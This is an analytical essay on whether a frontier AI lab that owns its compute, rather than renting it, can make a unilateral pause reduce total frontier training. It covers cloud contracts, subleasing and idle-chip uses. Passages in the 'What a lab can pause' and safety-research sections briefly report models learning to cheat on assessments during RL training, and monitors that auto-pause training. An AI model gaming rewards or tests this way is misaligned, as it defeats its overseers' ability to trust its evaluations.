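# Whether an AI lab that owns its compute can make a unilateral pause meaningful

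## The argument and who owns the computers

An artificial intelligence lab makes a unilateral pause when it stops or delays some of its most advanced development without an agreement that its competitors will do the same. The relevant labs are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train AI models at or near the most capable level. Their work requires compute, which the economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, defines as the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab runs. He divides its use into research that trains stronger models, research that makes models less likely to cause harm, and inference, which means running a finished model. All three use the same chips, so a chip in use for one is unavailable for the others.

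Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, it improves by trial, error and reward. A lab that trains frontier models in its own data centres is an integrated owner, while a lab that uses compute belonging to a cloud company or another provider is a renter.

A joint pause by AI labs could violate American competition law. A contributor to the legal publication Lawfare points out that rivals who halt their work together have agreed to hold back products, and that a court would find this illegal if it treated the agreement as a restriction of output. A lab that stops alone makes no such agreement, but few people inside the labs think stopping alone would work. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition for a slowdown, conceding that "intense competitive pressure"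 kept any single lab from slowing down alone, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi had the same impression from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public, which was that the company will not slow down on its own.

The usual worry is that a lab that pauses loses customers and falls behind its competitors. Another, more physical worry is where the chips go.

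### The argument in premises

No published text seems to set out the whole argument linking one lab's stopped training run to another lab's new one. The version below is a reconstruction from parts that appear in economic models, business reporting and online discussion.

1. A lab that stops training frees the compute that its training was using.
2. If the lab is a renter, that compute belongs to a supplier, and the supplier earns more by reselling it than by leaving it dark.
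3. Rival labs are short of compute and will buy it.
4. Rivals will put much of what they buy into training frontier models.
5. So a renter's pause changes who trains, and hardly changes how much frontier training happens.
6. An owner decides for itself what its idle data centres do. It can switch them off, or turn them over to customers or safety research, and no supplier is in a position to resell them.
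7. So an owner's unilateral pause can reduce the total amount of frontier training, and a renter's mostly cannot.

There is good evidence that rivals would buy the compute. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried under that title by Hindustan Times, described executives negotiating personally for chips. It also reported, citing the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, that the hourly price of Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract had risen 60 percent in a year. The supplier may not even need a buyer, because it could use the compute for its own models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it compute, are also its competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

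A renter that stops training does not have to give up its chips. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and its customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Such a lab could stop a training run and soon use the same chips to serve customers. It would also have a reason to keep them, since some leases oblige the tenant to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. In Gan's model, a lab's shares of compute for customers, capability research and safety research always sum to one, so any compute taken from capability research goes to customers or safety research. The model does not include a landlord. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) has a variant in which the freed compute goes to customers gradually. If these models describe a real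 pause well, a renter that keeps paying can do nearly everything with its chips that an owner can, and the difference between them is limited to cases where the renter wants to stop paying.

It is also far from certain that a reseller would sell the compute to a frontier lab. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Many other buyers don't train frontier models. However, demand is growing fastest among the frontier labs.

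The premise about owners concerns what they can do with spare capacity, but owners have other plans for it. The clearest case is Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. In May 2026 it agreed to lease Anthropic a data centre named Colossus 1. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces Musk's explanation: he was comfortable with the lease because the company had already moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2, and it reserved the right to reclaim the compute. SpaceX wasn't pausing, but it leased a rival capacity that it no longer needed for training, which, according to the argument, only landlords do.

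A lab that owns every chip it uses can still lose researchers during a pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on an online forum, argues that staff who dislike a pause may leave and speed up another company's work.

### What a lab can pause

"Pause" can refer to several different decisions, which free very different amounts of compute. Proposals often don't specify which one they mean. For example, Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated Pausing* that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause "certain research and development activities", and that other developers should then pause too.

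The argument fits a pause in pretraining best. A big pretraining run ties up a large number of closely connected chips for weeks or months, and a rival would want that kind of block for its own run.

RL training is different, and the pauses of 2026 began there. Fortune (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their RL environments, the tasks and settings in which a model practises, as one source of the misbehaviour that worried them. A model can learn to collect its reward in a way its trainers never intended, for instance by cheating on an assessment. OpenAI brought in monitoring tools that alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and trigger an automatic pause if nobody can resolve the alert in that window. Such a pause might last an afternoon, and no cloud provider could rent the chips to another customer that quickly, so it makes no difference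 who owns them.

A lab can also finish a model and decline to release it. That frees almost no training compute, since the lab keeps working on the next model. It may even make more compute available for training, because the chips that would have served the new model to customers can be used for training instead.

Stopping the lab's own use of a model is a separate step that is easier to forget. Gan assumes, as many do, that better models speed up research by helping with it. If so, a lab that keeps using a strong model internally still gets faster. This use also takes a fair amount of compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and internal use of its model Claude.

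Finally, a lab can stop buying new compute. This frees no compute today, and owning data centres gives a lab much less of an advantage here than the argument suggests. An owner that cancels a chip order is in the same position as a renter that declines a lease, because the manufacturer sells the chips to the next customer. An owner can leave its existing data centres idle, but it has no control over chips it never bought.

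### When a pause counts as meaningful

A pause can be meaningful in at least three senses, and it is worth keeping them apart because ownership affects them differently.

The most direct way a pause can matter is by reducing total frontier training across all labs. Suppose a lab takes an amount of compute *F* off frontier training, and a fraction *L* of it, called the leakage, ends up in rivals' frontier training. The total then falls by *F* × (1 − *L*). If a lab frees 100,000 chips and its rivals train frontier models on 60,000 of them, the pause has removed 40,000 chips' worth of training. In the reconstructed argument, *L* is close to one for labs that rent their compute and can be zero for labs that own it.

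The calculation also depends on when the lab pauses, because compute grows while it waits. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a lab that stopped for six months would come back with twice the chips. He assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, so the lab would restart about 1.4 times as fast as it would have gone at that stage without the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this catch-up over the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to outdoing human scientists. Holding a dangerous model for longer adds risk, while crossing the later stages faster removes some. The two effects balance for a pause that begins at month 12.8, and a later pause increases the total risk. The exact month depends on the model's assumptions, so it isn't reliable. But the mechanism is a real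 problem for the idea of an owner leaving its machines off, since the idle machines remain available for a sudden restart.

A pause can also be meaningful in the sense that rivals, governments and the lab's own investors believe it. They have most reason to believe a credible commitment, meaning a promise that the lab could not break or would lose heavily by breaking. An owner that has kept all its chips can start again whenever it likes, but a renter that gave up its capacity during a shortage cannot, because somebody else is using it. So the ownership that makes a pause more effective could also make it less convincing.

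The last sense is that the lab uses the time for safety. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at 5 percent of the lab's compute multiplies the danger at every later stage by about 0.36. If safety research taught nothing, slowing down could just mean more months with a dangerous model. Gan derives the 0.36 from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about how far a regime of safety assessments would cut the risk, not from a measurement.

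He also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because in his model rivals slow down only partly. This is true even if no chips leak to rivals, and any that did would weaken the effect further.

### Who owns what at the end of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. It found that Google held the most, mainly in TPUs, the AI chips Google designs itself. According to longform.social, which relays Epoch AI's estimates, Microsoft was a distant second with the equivalent of just under 3.5 million H100 chips, followed by Amazon with roughly 2.5 million and Meta with 2.25 million.

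An AI lab does not necessarily control its parent company's computers, though. Google divides its compute among the lab Google DeepMind, its other products and outside cloud customers, as Epoch AI explains, and Anthropic is one of those customers. If DeepMind stopped a training run, the chips would return to a pool from which Google also supplies a direct competitor, and Google's management would decide whether they stayed idle. DeepMind has limited say even in ordinary times. The Wall Street Journal's sources describe co-founder Sergey Brin reshuffling compute outside the formal process, and say Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, was frustrated at how little went to long-term research. Meta looks closer to the owner in the argument. It runs its own data centres, and when Anthropic asked for capacity, Meta debated the request and decided against it for now.

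For practical purposes OpenAI is still a renter, though its position changed during 2026. In March, *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble* (Tangermann) relayed a CNBC report, based on inside sources, that the company owned no data centre outright and bought capacity from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and others. By July it was spending $30 billion on a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia, according to *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026). In November it made public promises about "the campuses we own and operate", quoted in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as 'compute campuses,' unveils new framework* (Shapero). The claim that OpenAI owns nothing is therefore probably out of date, but there is no clear evidence of a finished data centre that it owns and uses to train its models. Its biggest projects also include leases. In August it agreed to a 20-year lease on a site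 in Ohio that could grow to 8 gigawatts and is owned by SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US* (Hürriyet Daily News).

Anthropic also leases compute, although the name of its programme, Anthropic Direct, suggests otherwise. Partners find the land and power, then build and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. The Financial Times, as relayed by the Greek paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος in *Anthropic* (2026), describes the programme as chips under Anthropic's own control in data centres that developers build to its specification. Anthropic mostly doesn't own what it controls, however. The investors Macquarie and GIC own and pay for one group of new American sites, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else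 pays for them*. Even the chips can belong to a third party. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a financing vehicle that bought TPUs from Google, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt. Lenders owed that much would want the chips to keep earning money if Anthropic stopped paying.

| Company | Position at the end of 2026 | Mixed or unsettled cases | Sources |
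|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owner of the largest fleet, mostly its own TPUs | Rents compute to outside customers, including Anthropic | Epoch AI; Forlini |
| Meta | Owner; runs its own data centres | Does not own every chip it uses | Hindustan Times; Epoch AI |
| Microsoft | Owner of the second-largest fleet | Landlord to OpenAI and Anthropic, and their competitor | longform.social; Forlini |
| Amazon | Owner of the third-largest fleet | Landlord to OpenAI and Anthropic, and their competitor | longform.social; Forlini |
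| SpaceX/xAI | Owner; trains at Colossus 2 | Leases Colossus 1 to Anthropic | Willison |
| OpenAI | Renter of nearly all its compute | 20-year lease in Ohio; own project in Georgia; no finished site of its own confirmed | Hürriyet Daily News; Collins; Shapero |
| Anthropic | Renter of nearly all its compute | Sites that partners build for it and own; TPUs on lease | Forlini; Dina; Tom's Hardware |

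The fleet rankings in the table date from the end of 2025, and the order may have shifted since.

In mixed cases, knowing whether a lab owns or rents its chips is not enough to tell who would decide what happens to them after a pause. De Andres (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider*, describes a site in Nueces County, Texas, that Hut 8 is developing. Nvidia holds the lease, Lambda sells the cloud service, and Anthropic is the customer. If Anthropic stopped training there, at least three other firms would have an interest in how the chips were used next. By contrast, Anthropic (2025) describes the data centres that the developer Fluidstack is building in Texas and New York as "custom built" for its own work. A tenant that has a whole site to itself and keeps paying a long lease may have more control over its idle chips than DeepMind has over Google's.

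## What happens to rented capacity when the tenant stops training

A lab that stops training usually still holds its rented machines. The argument against renters assumes that the supplier can resell them, but under the largest contracts whose terms are public, the tenant has to pay for years, and while it pays, the supplier has no right to put another customer on them. Someone else can use the machines only if the tenant releases them, subleases them, stops paying or lets the contract run out. How soon any of that can happen depends on the type of contract.

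### Renting by the hour and by the month

On-demand rental is the loosest arrangement. The tenant pays by the hour and can stop at any time without owing anything more. The machines then return to the supplier's pool, and the supplier can rent them out again the same day. If labs trained frontier models this way, the argument would be right, because a lab would lose its machines as soon as it paused.

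Labs can't do much frontier training on demand, though, since a large run needs a guaranteed block of chips. In a shortage, even on-demand customers hold on to the chips they have. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026, suppliers had sold out of every type of GPU, and customers would not give up the ones they had even though prices had risen. A lab that planned to restart training in a month would probably also keep its machines, paying by the hour while they sat idle, because it might not find others.

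A tenant with a reservation gets a fixed block of machines for an agreed period. If it stops training, it keeps the machines and still pays for all of them. This is common, because teams stop to prepare data, fix code or rethink a model. BriefGlance's *Mithril Aims to Recoup Billions in Wasted AI Compute Power* (2026) cites industry estimates that between 20 and 60 percent of reserved GPU capacity is idle at any moment. The figures come through Mithril, which sells a remedy for idle GPUs, so they may be too high.

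Mithril's arrangement is the closest described here to the one imagined in the argument. When a customer pauses a training job, Mithril saves its state, wipes the machines and offers them to other customers on a spot market, where prices vary and a user can lose a machine at short notice. The original tenant earns credits for each hour others use its GPUs. Mithril promises to restart the job within minutes when the tenant wants to resume.

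So a supplier can resell a pausing tenant's capacity, but in this case only because the tenant has chosen to offer it. The resold capacity is also of limited use to a frontier lab. BriefGlance notes that the risk of interruption makes spot capacity unsuitable for long, important training jobs. A rival could run small experiments on it, but starting a three-month pretraining run would be reckless because the original tenant could reclaim the machines at any time.

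Short contracts are also getting harder to find. Hindustan Times reported in October that established suppliers now want multi-year contracts with larger down payments. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, raised its minimum contract from one year to three, according to gmays in *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*. A shortage means that rivals would gladly buy any compute a pause freed, but it also lets suppliers hold tenants to longer contracts, so a pause frees less.

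### Multi-year take-or-pay contracts

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's contracts are the best documented because the company had to describe them in its prospectus.

Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) cites an analysis of the prospectus by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, which found that Anthropic mostly cannot cancel its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft unless the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. Anthropic must also pay if it uses only part of the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments and adds that they fall due only as the suppliers deliver.

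| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | How the contract can end early | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Mostly only after a serious, uncorrected breach | Sean; Infobae |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Mostly only after a serious, uncorrected breach | Sean; Infobae |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mostly only after a serious, uncorrected breach | Sean; Infobae |
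| SpaceX | At most $120.5 billion, through 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Infobae |

If Anthropic stopped a large training run on chips it rents from Google under a take-or-pay contract, it would still pay the rent and decide what the chips did. Google couldn't rent them to OpenAI unless Anthropic released them. In this respect, a tenant with such a contract is in much the same position as an owner.

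The two sides might agree on a release, and rental prices would affect which of them wanted one. If prices had risen since they signed, Google could earn more from a new customer and might gladly release Anthropic. But the capacity would also be worth more than Anthropic was paying, so Anthropic might prefer to sublease the chips, if its contract allowed that. If prices had fallen, Anthropic would want to leave and Google would have good reason to refuse.

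Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much looser. In May, SpaceX's prospectus described payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and a right for either party to leave on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). The companies have since enlarged the deal. According to Infobae, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither party can leave during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

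Infobae calculates that the contracts could end as early as late April and late June. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives early April and the end of May. The estimates probably differ because the day of the month on which the initial periods end is not known. By either estimate, if Anthropic had stopped training in early December 2026, it would have kept and paid for all of these machines for at least four months, and some of them for six or seven.

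SpaceX has the same right to give notice, so it could take the compute back even if Anthropic were training at full speed. It is unclear whether either company has started to leave. In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts suggested that the arrangement would end by the middle of 2027, but Infobae knew of no cancellation notice. By 30 November, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Anthropic was handing chips back. A few days later, World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reported that Anthropic had recently taken on more of SpaceX's surplus.

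The longer a lab's contracts, the less capacity it gives up by letting them expire during a pause. Anthropic's run from one year to 20, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. If a lab's contracts all lasted five years and expired at an even rate, a fifth would run out each year, so a six-month pause with no renewals would release a tenth of its rented compute. With one-year contracts, it would release half. A fast-growing lab would give up less than this calculation suggests, since most of its contracts are recent and won't expire for years.

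### What the public terms leave out

Much about these contracts is still secret. The reported terms cover payment and cancellation, but not whether Anthropic may sublease. If it may, other companies could be using its compute within weeks of a pause. If it needs the supplier's permission, the supplier can influence who uses the compute next, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all compete with the labs most likely to take it.

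The contracts are mostly private. US securities rules can require a company to publish its most important agreements, and in May SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing those with Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX based its case for keeping them private on the 90-day exit, though the terms have since become longer. Google and Amazon report their deals with Anthropic only as part of larger totals in their accounts, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

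Anthropic also blacked out the total of its commitments in its October prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. An amended version in November gave the total as about $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. It is unclear how much of that is binding. Reuters had reported in September that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 percent of an earlier $518 billion total or would have to pay it regardless of use. If the share is still similar, Anthropic might be able to give up a fifth of the compute without the supplier's agreement, but there is no public breakdown of which fifth.

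Even less is public about OpenAI's contracts. Because the company filed its prospectus confidentially, as Tom's Hardware notes, outsiders know the headline size and length of some deals, such as the 20-year lease in Ohio, but not the minimum payments or the conditions for leaving. Any claim about what Oracle could do with OpenAI's machines during a pause is therefore partly a guess based on Anthropic's terms.

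### Sites built for one tenant

The longest commitments are leases on data centres that a developer builds for a single customer. The newsletter capefearadvisors lists a 20-year lease between Anthropic and the developer TeraWulf for roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, which TeraWulf will deliver during 2027 and 2028. During a pause, the tenant of such a site still pays the rent and decides what runs there, and the landlord can't bring in anyone else until the lease ends or the tenant defaults.

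Often the tenant leases the chips separately from the building and its power. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power terms run for 20 years and its chip leases for five. So the owner of the chips could take them back after five years and lease them to another lab, while Anthropic still held a powered building with no chips in it. During a pause of a few months, Anthropic would still hold both the chips and the power.

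Developers' financing makes them less likely to release a tenant early. According to Global Data Center Hub, the tenant's promise to pay lets a developer finance construction. Banks are arranging a $4.5 billion loan for CoreWeave, secured by GPUs and tied to a contract with Meta. Waters (2026) argues in *The Pump Before the Dump* that the banks are therefore relying on Meta's credit. CoreWeave's own bonds yield about 18 percent, which is what investors demand from a risky borrower. If Meta wanted to pause and return the machines, CoreWeave would have to justify to its lenders any decision to release its best customer, so it would probably hold Meta to the contract or insist on an equally reliable replacement.

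Leases on unfinished sites create another problem for a pausing lab. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. If it stopped training in 2027, the machines covered by those leases would still arrive. Its rivals would not get them, but Anthropic would end the pause with more compute than it had at the start and could make up for lost time faster.

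### Tenants who sublease

Reports from December 2026 describe a quicker way for idle capacity to reach other companies. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, GPU brokers described AI startups quietly passing on rented servers they didn't need. According to World Journal, which relays the report, one broker said a well-known startup had begun reselling its spare compute even though its main AI business earned tens of millions of dollars a month. A server broker had expected AI companies to start renting out their clusters whenever they weren't training new models on them.

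A lab that stops training still owes rent on its machines, so it has a reason to look for someone to share the bill. Finding a new user is up to the lab, because the supplier is already being paid and has no reason to look for one. A lab pausing out of concern about safety could therefore decline to sublease. It would then pay the full rent for machines that earned nothing, and how long it could do that would depend on its finances.

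The evidence is limited because the reports don't identify the brokers, the startup or the buyers. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, calls the market small but growing. The startup, with revenue of tens of millions a month, is also much smaller than Anthropic, which spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter. Anthropic is short of chips for its own customers, so it would have little reason to sublease.

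Other reports suggest that some tenants do want to get out of their leases. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天* describes a GPU contract trading event, organised by the company Haight Street Compute, where 59 percent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy. Some of the sellers were AI companies trying to pass on leases they had signed. An executive at a firm that runs models for customers said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 percent within weeks.

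People who trade at such an event are not a representative sample of the market, since those who are happy with their leases have no reason to attend. According to World Journal, TechCrunch found that rental indices from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn had stayed fairly stable, and took this to mean that compute was misallocated rather than in surplus. The indices are also limited, because most of their data come from neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, rather than from the large providers that dominate the market.

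If TechCrunch is right, subleasing moves compute from companies that rented too much to companies that rented too little. Some of the companies that rented too little could be frontier labs, but more seem to be startups. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch*, Ornn also works as a broker, placing spare capacity from neoclouds and data centres with startups that will pay for short contracts. A frontier lab that needed tens of thousands of connected chips would not get them by combining small amounts of spare capacity, though it might take over one large cluster from a single tenant.

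### Tenants who don't renew

The claim that suppliers resell freed capacity is strongest when a contract ends. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had been switching off AI servers rented from Oracle in recent months, after declining to renew the contract. The story, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026), reported that the servers used older Nvidia chips and no longer met Microsoft's specifications. Oracle had announced the deal in 2023 as a way to run the AI version of Microsoft's search engine Bing, but the price was never made public, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity*.

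Microsoft left its AI cloud deal with Oracle because the chips were old, not because it wanted to slow down, and it has been putting more money into its own data centres. The machines went back to Oracle, which could then use them as it chose. Oracle insisted that demand was strong even for older chips. In September its co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, had said that customers had renewed or newly contracted the GPU capacity up for renewal that quarter at prices 20 percent higher. Exame's *Microsoft encerra gradualmente acordo de nuvem para IA com Oracle* (2026) reports that most of those chips were at least four years old.

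This is good evidence that a supplier can find a new customer when a contract ends, and can even charge more. It doesn't show what happened to Microsoft's servers. Magouyrk spoke about two months before the Bloomberg story, so his figure may not include them, and he didn't separate customers who stayed from new ones. Oracle also had good reason to sound confident, because its shares fell about 4 percent on the news, according to Infobae's *Microsoft deja de utilizar servidores de Oracle* (2026).

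Chips that come off a multi-year contract are almost always several years old, and companies want the newest chips for their largest training runs. A rival that took over Microsoft's old servers would probably not pretrain a frontier model on them. But it could use them to serve its customers and move newer chips from that work to training, so even old compute can speed up a rival a little.

Renting can also involve more than two companies. In 2024 Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI arranged to run Microsoft's AI platform on Oracle's machines to give OpenAI more capacity, according to Exame. If OpenAI had stopped training under such an arrangement, Microsoft might have kept the machines for its own customers instead of returning them to Oracle.

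### Tenants who stop growing

A pausing lab is most likely to leave compute for its rivals by not signing contracts for more. Nobody has a claim on this new capacity, so the supplier only has to find another customer, without relying on a termination clause. In the same week as the Bloomberg report, for example, Microsoft turned down an expansion at a Texas data centre run by the British company Nscale that would have been worth tens of billions of dollars to Nscale, according to Infobae.

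Anthropic's monthly payment to SpaceX for compute rose from the $1.25 billion agreed in May to about $3.1 billion in the October prospectus. If Anthropic had paused in the summer and declined the extra capacity, SpaceX could have offered some $1.85 billion worth of compute a month to others or used it to train its own models. Google, which also rents compute from SpaceX, would have been an obvious candidate. Anthropic would have kept the machines it already had.

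A renter that pauses for a few months loses very little to its rivals, as long as it keeps paying and doesn't sublease. If the pause lasts two or three years, it loses more and more as its contracts expire and new capacity goes to others. An owner that stops buying chips loses the new capacity too, but it keeps its ageing fleet, while a renter would have to renew its contracts to keep the same chips.

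### Nvidia and the choice of tenants

A supplier may not be entirely free to choose its next customer. In July 2026 Nvidia introduced the AI Compute Partnership, a programme under which it promised to rent capacity in new AI data centres and guaranteed them a minimum income. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some participating cloud companies that they could lease its GPUs only to customers it had approved. Some partners were annoyed, and people inside Nvidia worried about competition law, so the company put some deals on hold.

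Nvidia denied this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* quotes a spokesperson saying the business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". That contradicts the idea that Nvidia had abandoned the programme, which the Journal had not claimed, but doesn't address whether Nvidia had asked to approve customers.

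If Nvidia did have such a veto, it could support or undermine a pause. It could stop a cloud company from passing a pausing lab's machines to the highest-bidding rival, or steer them towards a rival it wanted to help. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Nvidia was thinking about pauses. The programme is also modest. In November Nvidia cut its commitments to the cloud companies from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on those companies finding finance, according to Waters. Anthropic alone owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft more than eight times as much, and no report describes Nvidia claiming a say over who uses that compute.

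## What an owner can do with capacity it stops using

An owner that stops a training run can switch the machines off, use them to serve more customers, run another part of its business on them, give them to its safety researchers or lease them to somebody else. A lab on a long lease has much the same choice until the lease ends, if its terms allow, but an owner has it for the whole working life of the chips. How much the pause achieves depends on the choice, because most of these uses still help somebody build better models.

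### Switching the machines off

If an owner leaves its chips idle, neither it nor its rivals can use them to build anything. The chips earn nothing, and the owner keeps only the ability to turn them on again. This can tie up a lot of money. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), the 340-megawatt data centre of that name in Memphis cost about $12.9 billion to build.

To reduce training, a shutdown also has to include machines that were in use. xAI built Colossus 1 for its Grok models and reportedly used less than half of its capacity in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026), which cites the New York Times. An owner with that much spare capacity could switch off a third of its chips and train as much as before. An outsider would therefore need to know how busy the machines had been to judge what a shutdown achieved.

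### Serving customers

When an owner moves chips from training to inference, its customers get faster answers and higher usage limits. This doesn't produce a new model, but serving customers still helps the lab build its next one in several ways.

One option is to earn money by using the capacity to serve more customers. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, or nearly seven dollars for each dollar spent. Extra chips would earn less than that once the most eager customers had all they wanted, but a lab with a queue of customers could still earn a lot during a pause and spend it on compute afterwards.

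Customers also produce training material. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply compute to Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant. SpaceX said in its prospectus that Cursor's users generate prompts, successive drafts and design decisions, and that it expected this data to improve the training of Grok. A lab that served programmers during a six-month pause would collect such data the whole time.

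The biggest catch in moving chips from training to inference is that inference can also speed up research, because the models that work alongside a lab's staff can do more research with more chips. Suppose a lab uses 60,000 chips for training, 30,000 for customers and 10,000 to run models for its researchers. If it stops training and gives the training chips to the researchers' models, it has seven times as much machine labour as before. Some of that labour would go into finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, which the lab could use as soon as it resumed training.

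How serious this is depends on how much of the research models can do. If they mostly help people write code faster, the lab would soon run out of useful ways to use a sevenfold increase in inference. If they do most of the research, inference becomes one of its main inputs, and a lab that pauses training but runs its best model freely has hardly paused its research.

Even then, the need to test ideas would limit the extra machine labour. Researchers, human or not, often test ideas by training small models, and if the pause also stopped those experiments, untested ideas would pile up. So an owner that wants to keep its inference chips out of frontier research has to restrict its own use of its models as well as its experiments. Outsiders would struggle to see whether it had. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between training, research and customers, according to Tom's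 Hardware.

### Other business and safety research

Google and Meta can also use chips for search, advertising and recommendations. Much of this work uses models far smaller than frontier ones, so it contributes to frontier AI mainly through the money it earns.

The owner's other businesses already have chips. If Google's advertising team moved onto a cluster that had been training a frontier model, its old machines would be empty, and the pause would reduce frontier work only if none of that work moved onto them. The advertising business could absorb the freed compute only by doing more computing in total. This option also depends little on who owns the chips. A lab that owned all its data centres but sold only AI models wouldn't have it, while Microsoft could run its search engine on rented machines.

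Safety research looks like the best use of a pause, and some of it clearly does not advance the frontier. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities, for example, mostly means running it many times. Other safety work is harder to separate from work that advances capabilities. Researchers may have to train a model to cheat in order to test whether a monitor can catch it, and work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

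Another problem is how much compute safety researchers could use. Gan's calibration puts safety research at 5 percent of a lab's compute. If the lab had been using half of its compute for training, moving all of that to safety would give safety researchers 11 times as much as before. They would be unlikely to have 11 times as many experiments ready, so much of the compute would probably go to some other use.

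### Technical limits on switching

An owner can't move every cluster freely between these uses. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips work on one model and repeatedly wait for one another to exchange results, so the slowest chip and the slowest connection set the pace. Answering a customer's question takes only a small group of chips, so old hardware and slow links between buildings matter much less.

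Colossus 1 had both problems. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays connecting the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel ten miles through optical fibre, compared with about half a microsecond to cross a 100-metre hall. The site also had an ageing network and several generations of Nvidia chips.

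Epoch AI estimates the mix at about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer B200s. The B200s make up 13 percent of the chips but provide more than a quarter of the compute. In a run that gave every chip an equal share of the work, they would spend much of their time waiting for the others. SpaceX's newer sites use a single generation of chip, which avoids the problem.

Chips are easier to move out of pretraining than into it. A cluster built for pretraining can serve customers well, although its expensive network is then partly wasted. Older machines that have been serving customers may be useless for a large training run. RL training falls in between, because much of it is running the model to produce attempts at a task.

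Software restricts switching too. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need code written for them, and most AI developers write mainly for Nvidia's chips. Amazon doesn't sell Trainium chips and runs them only in its own data centres, according to *Anthropic Locks Every Compute Channel While xAI Rents Out Its Castle* (2026). Anthropic is an exception because it has built software that spreads its work across TPUs, Trainium, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. If Google DeepMind stopped a training run and Google decided to sell the capacity, Anthropic could therefore use the TPUs sooner than most.

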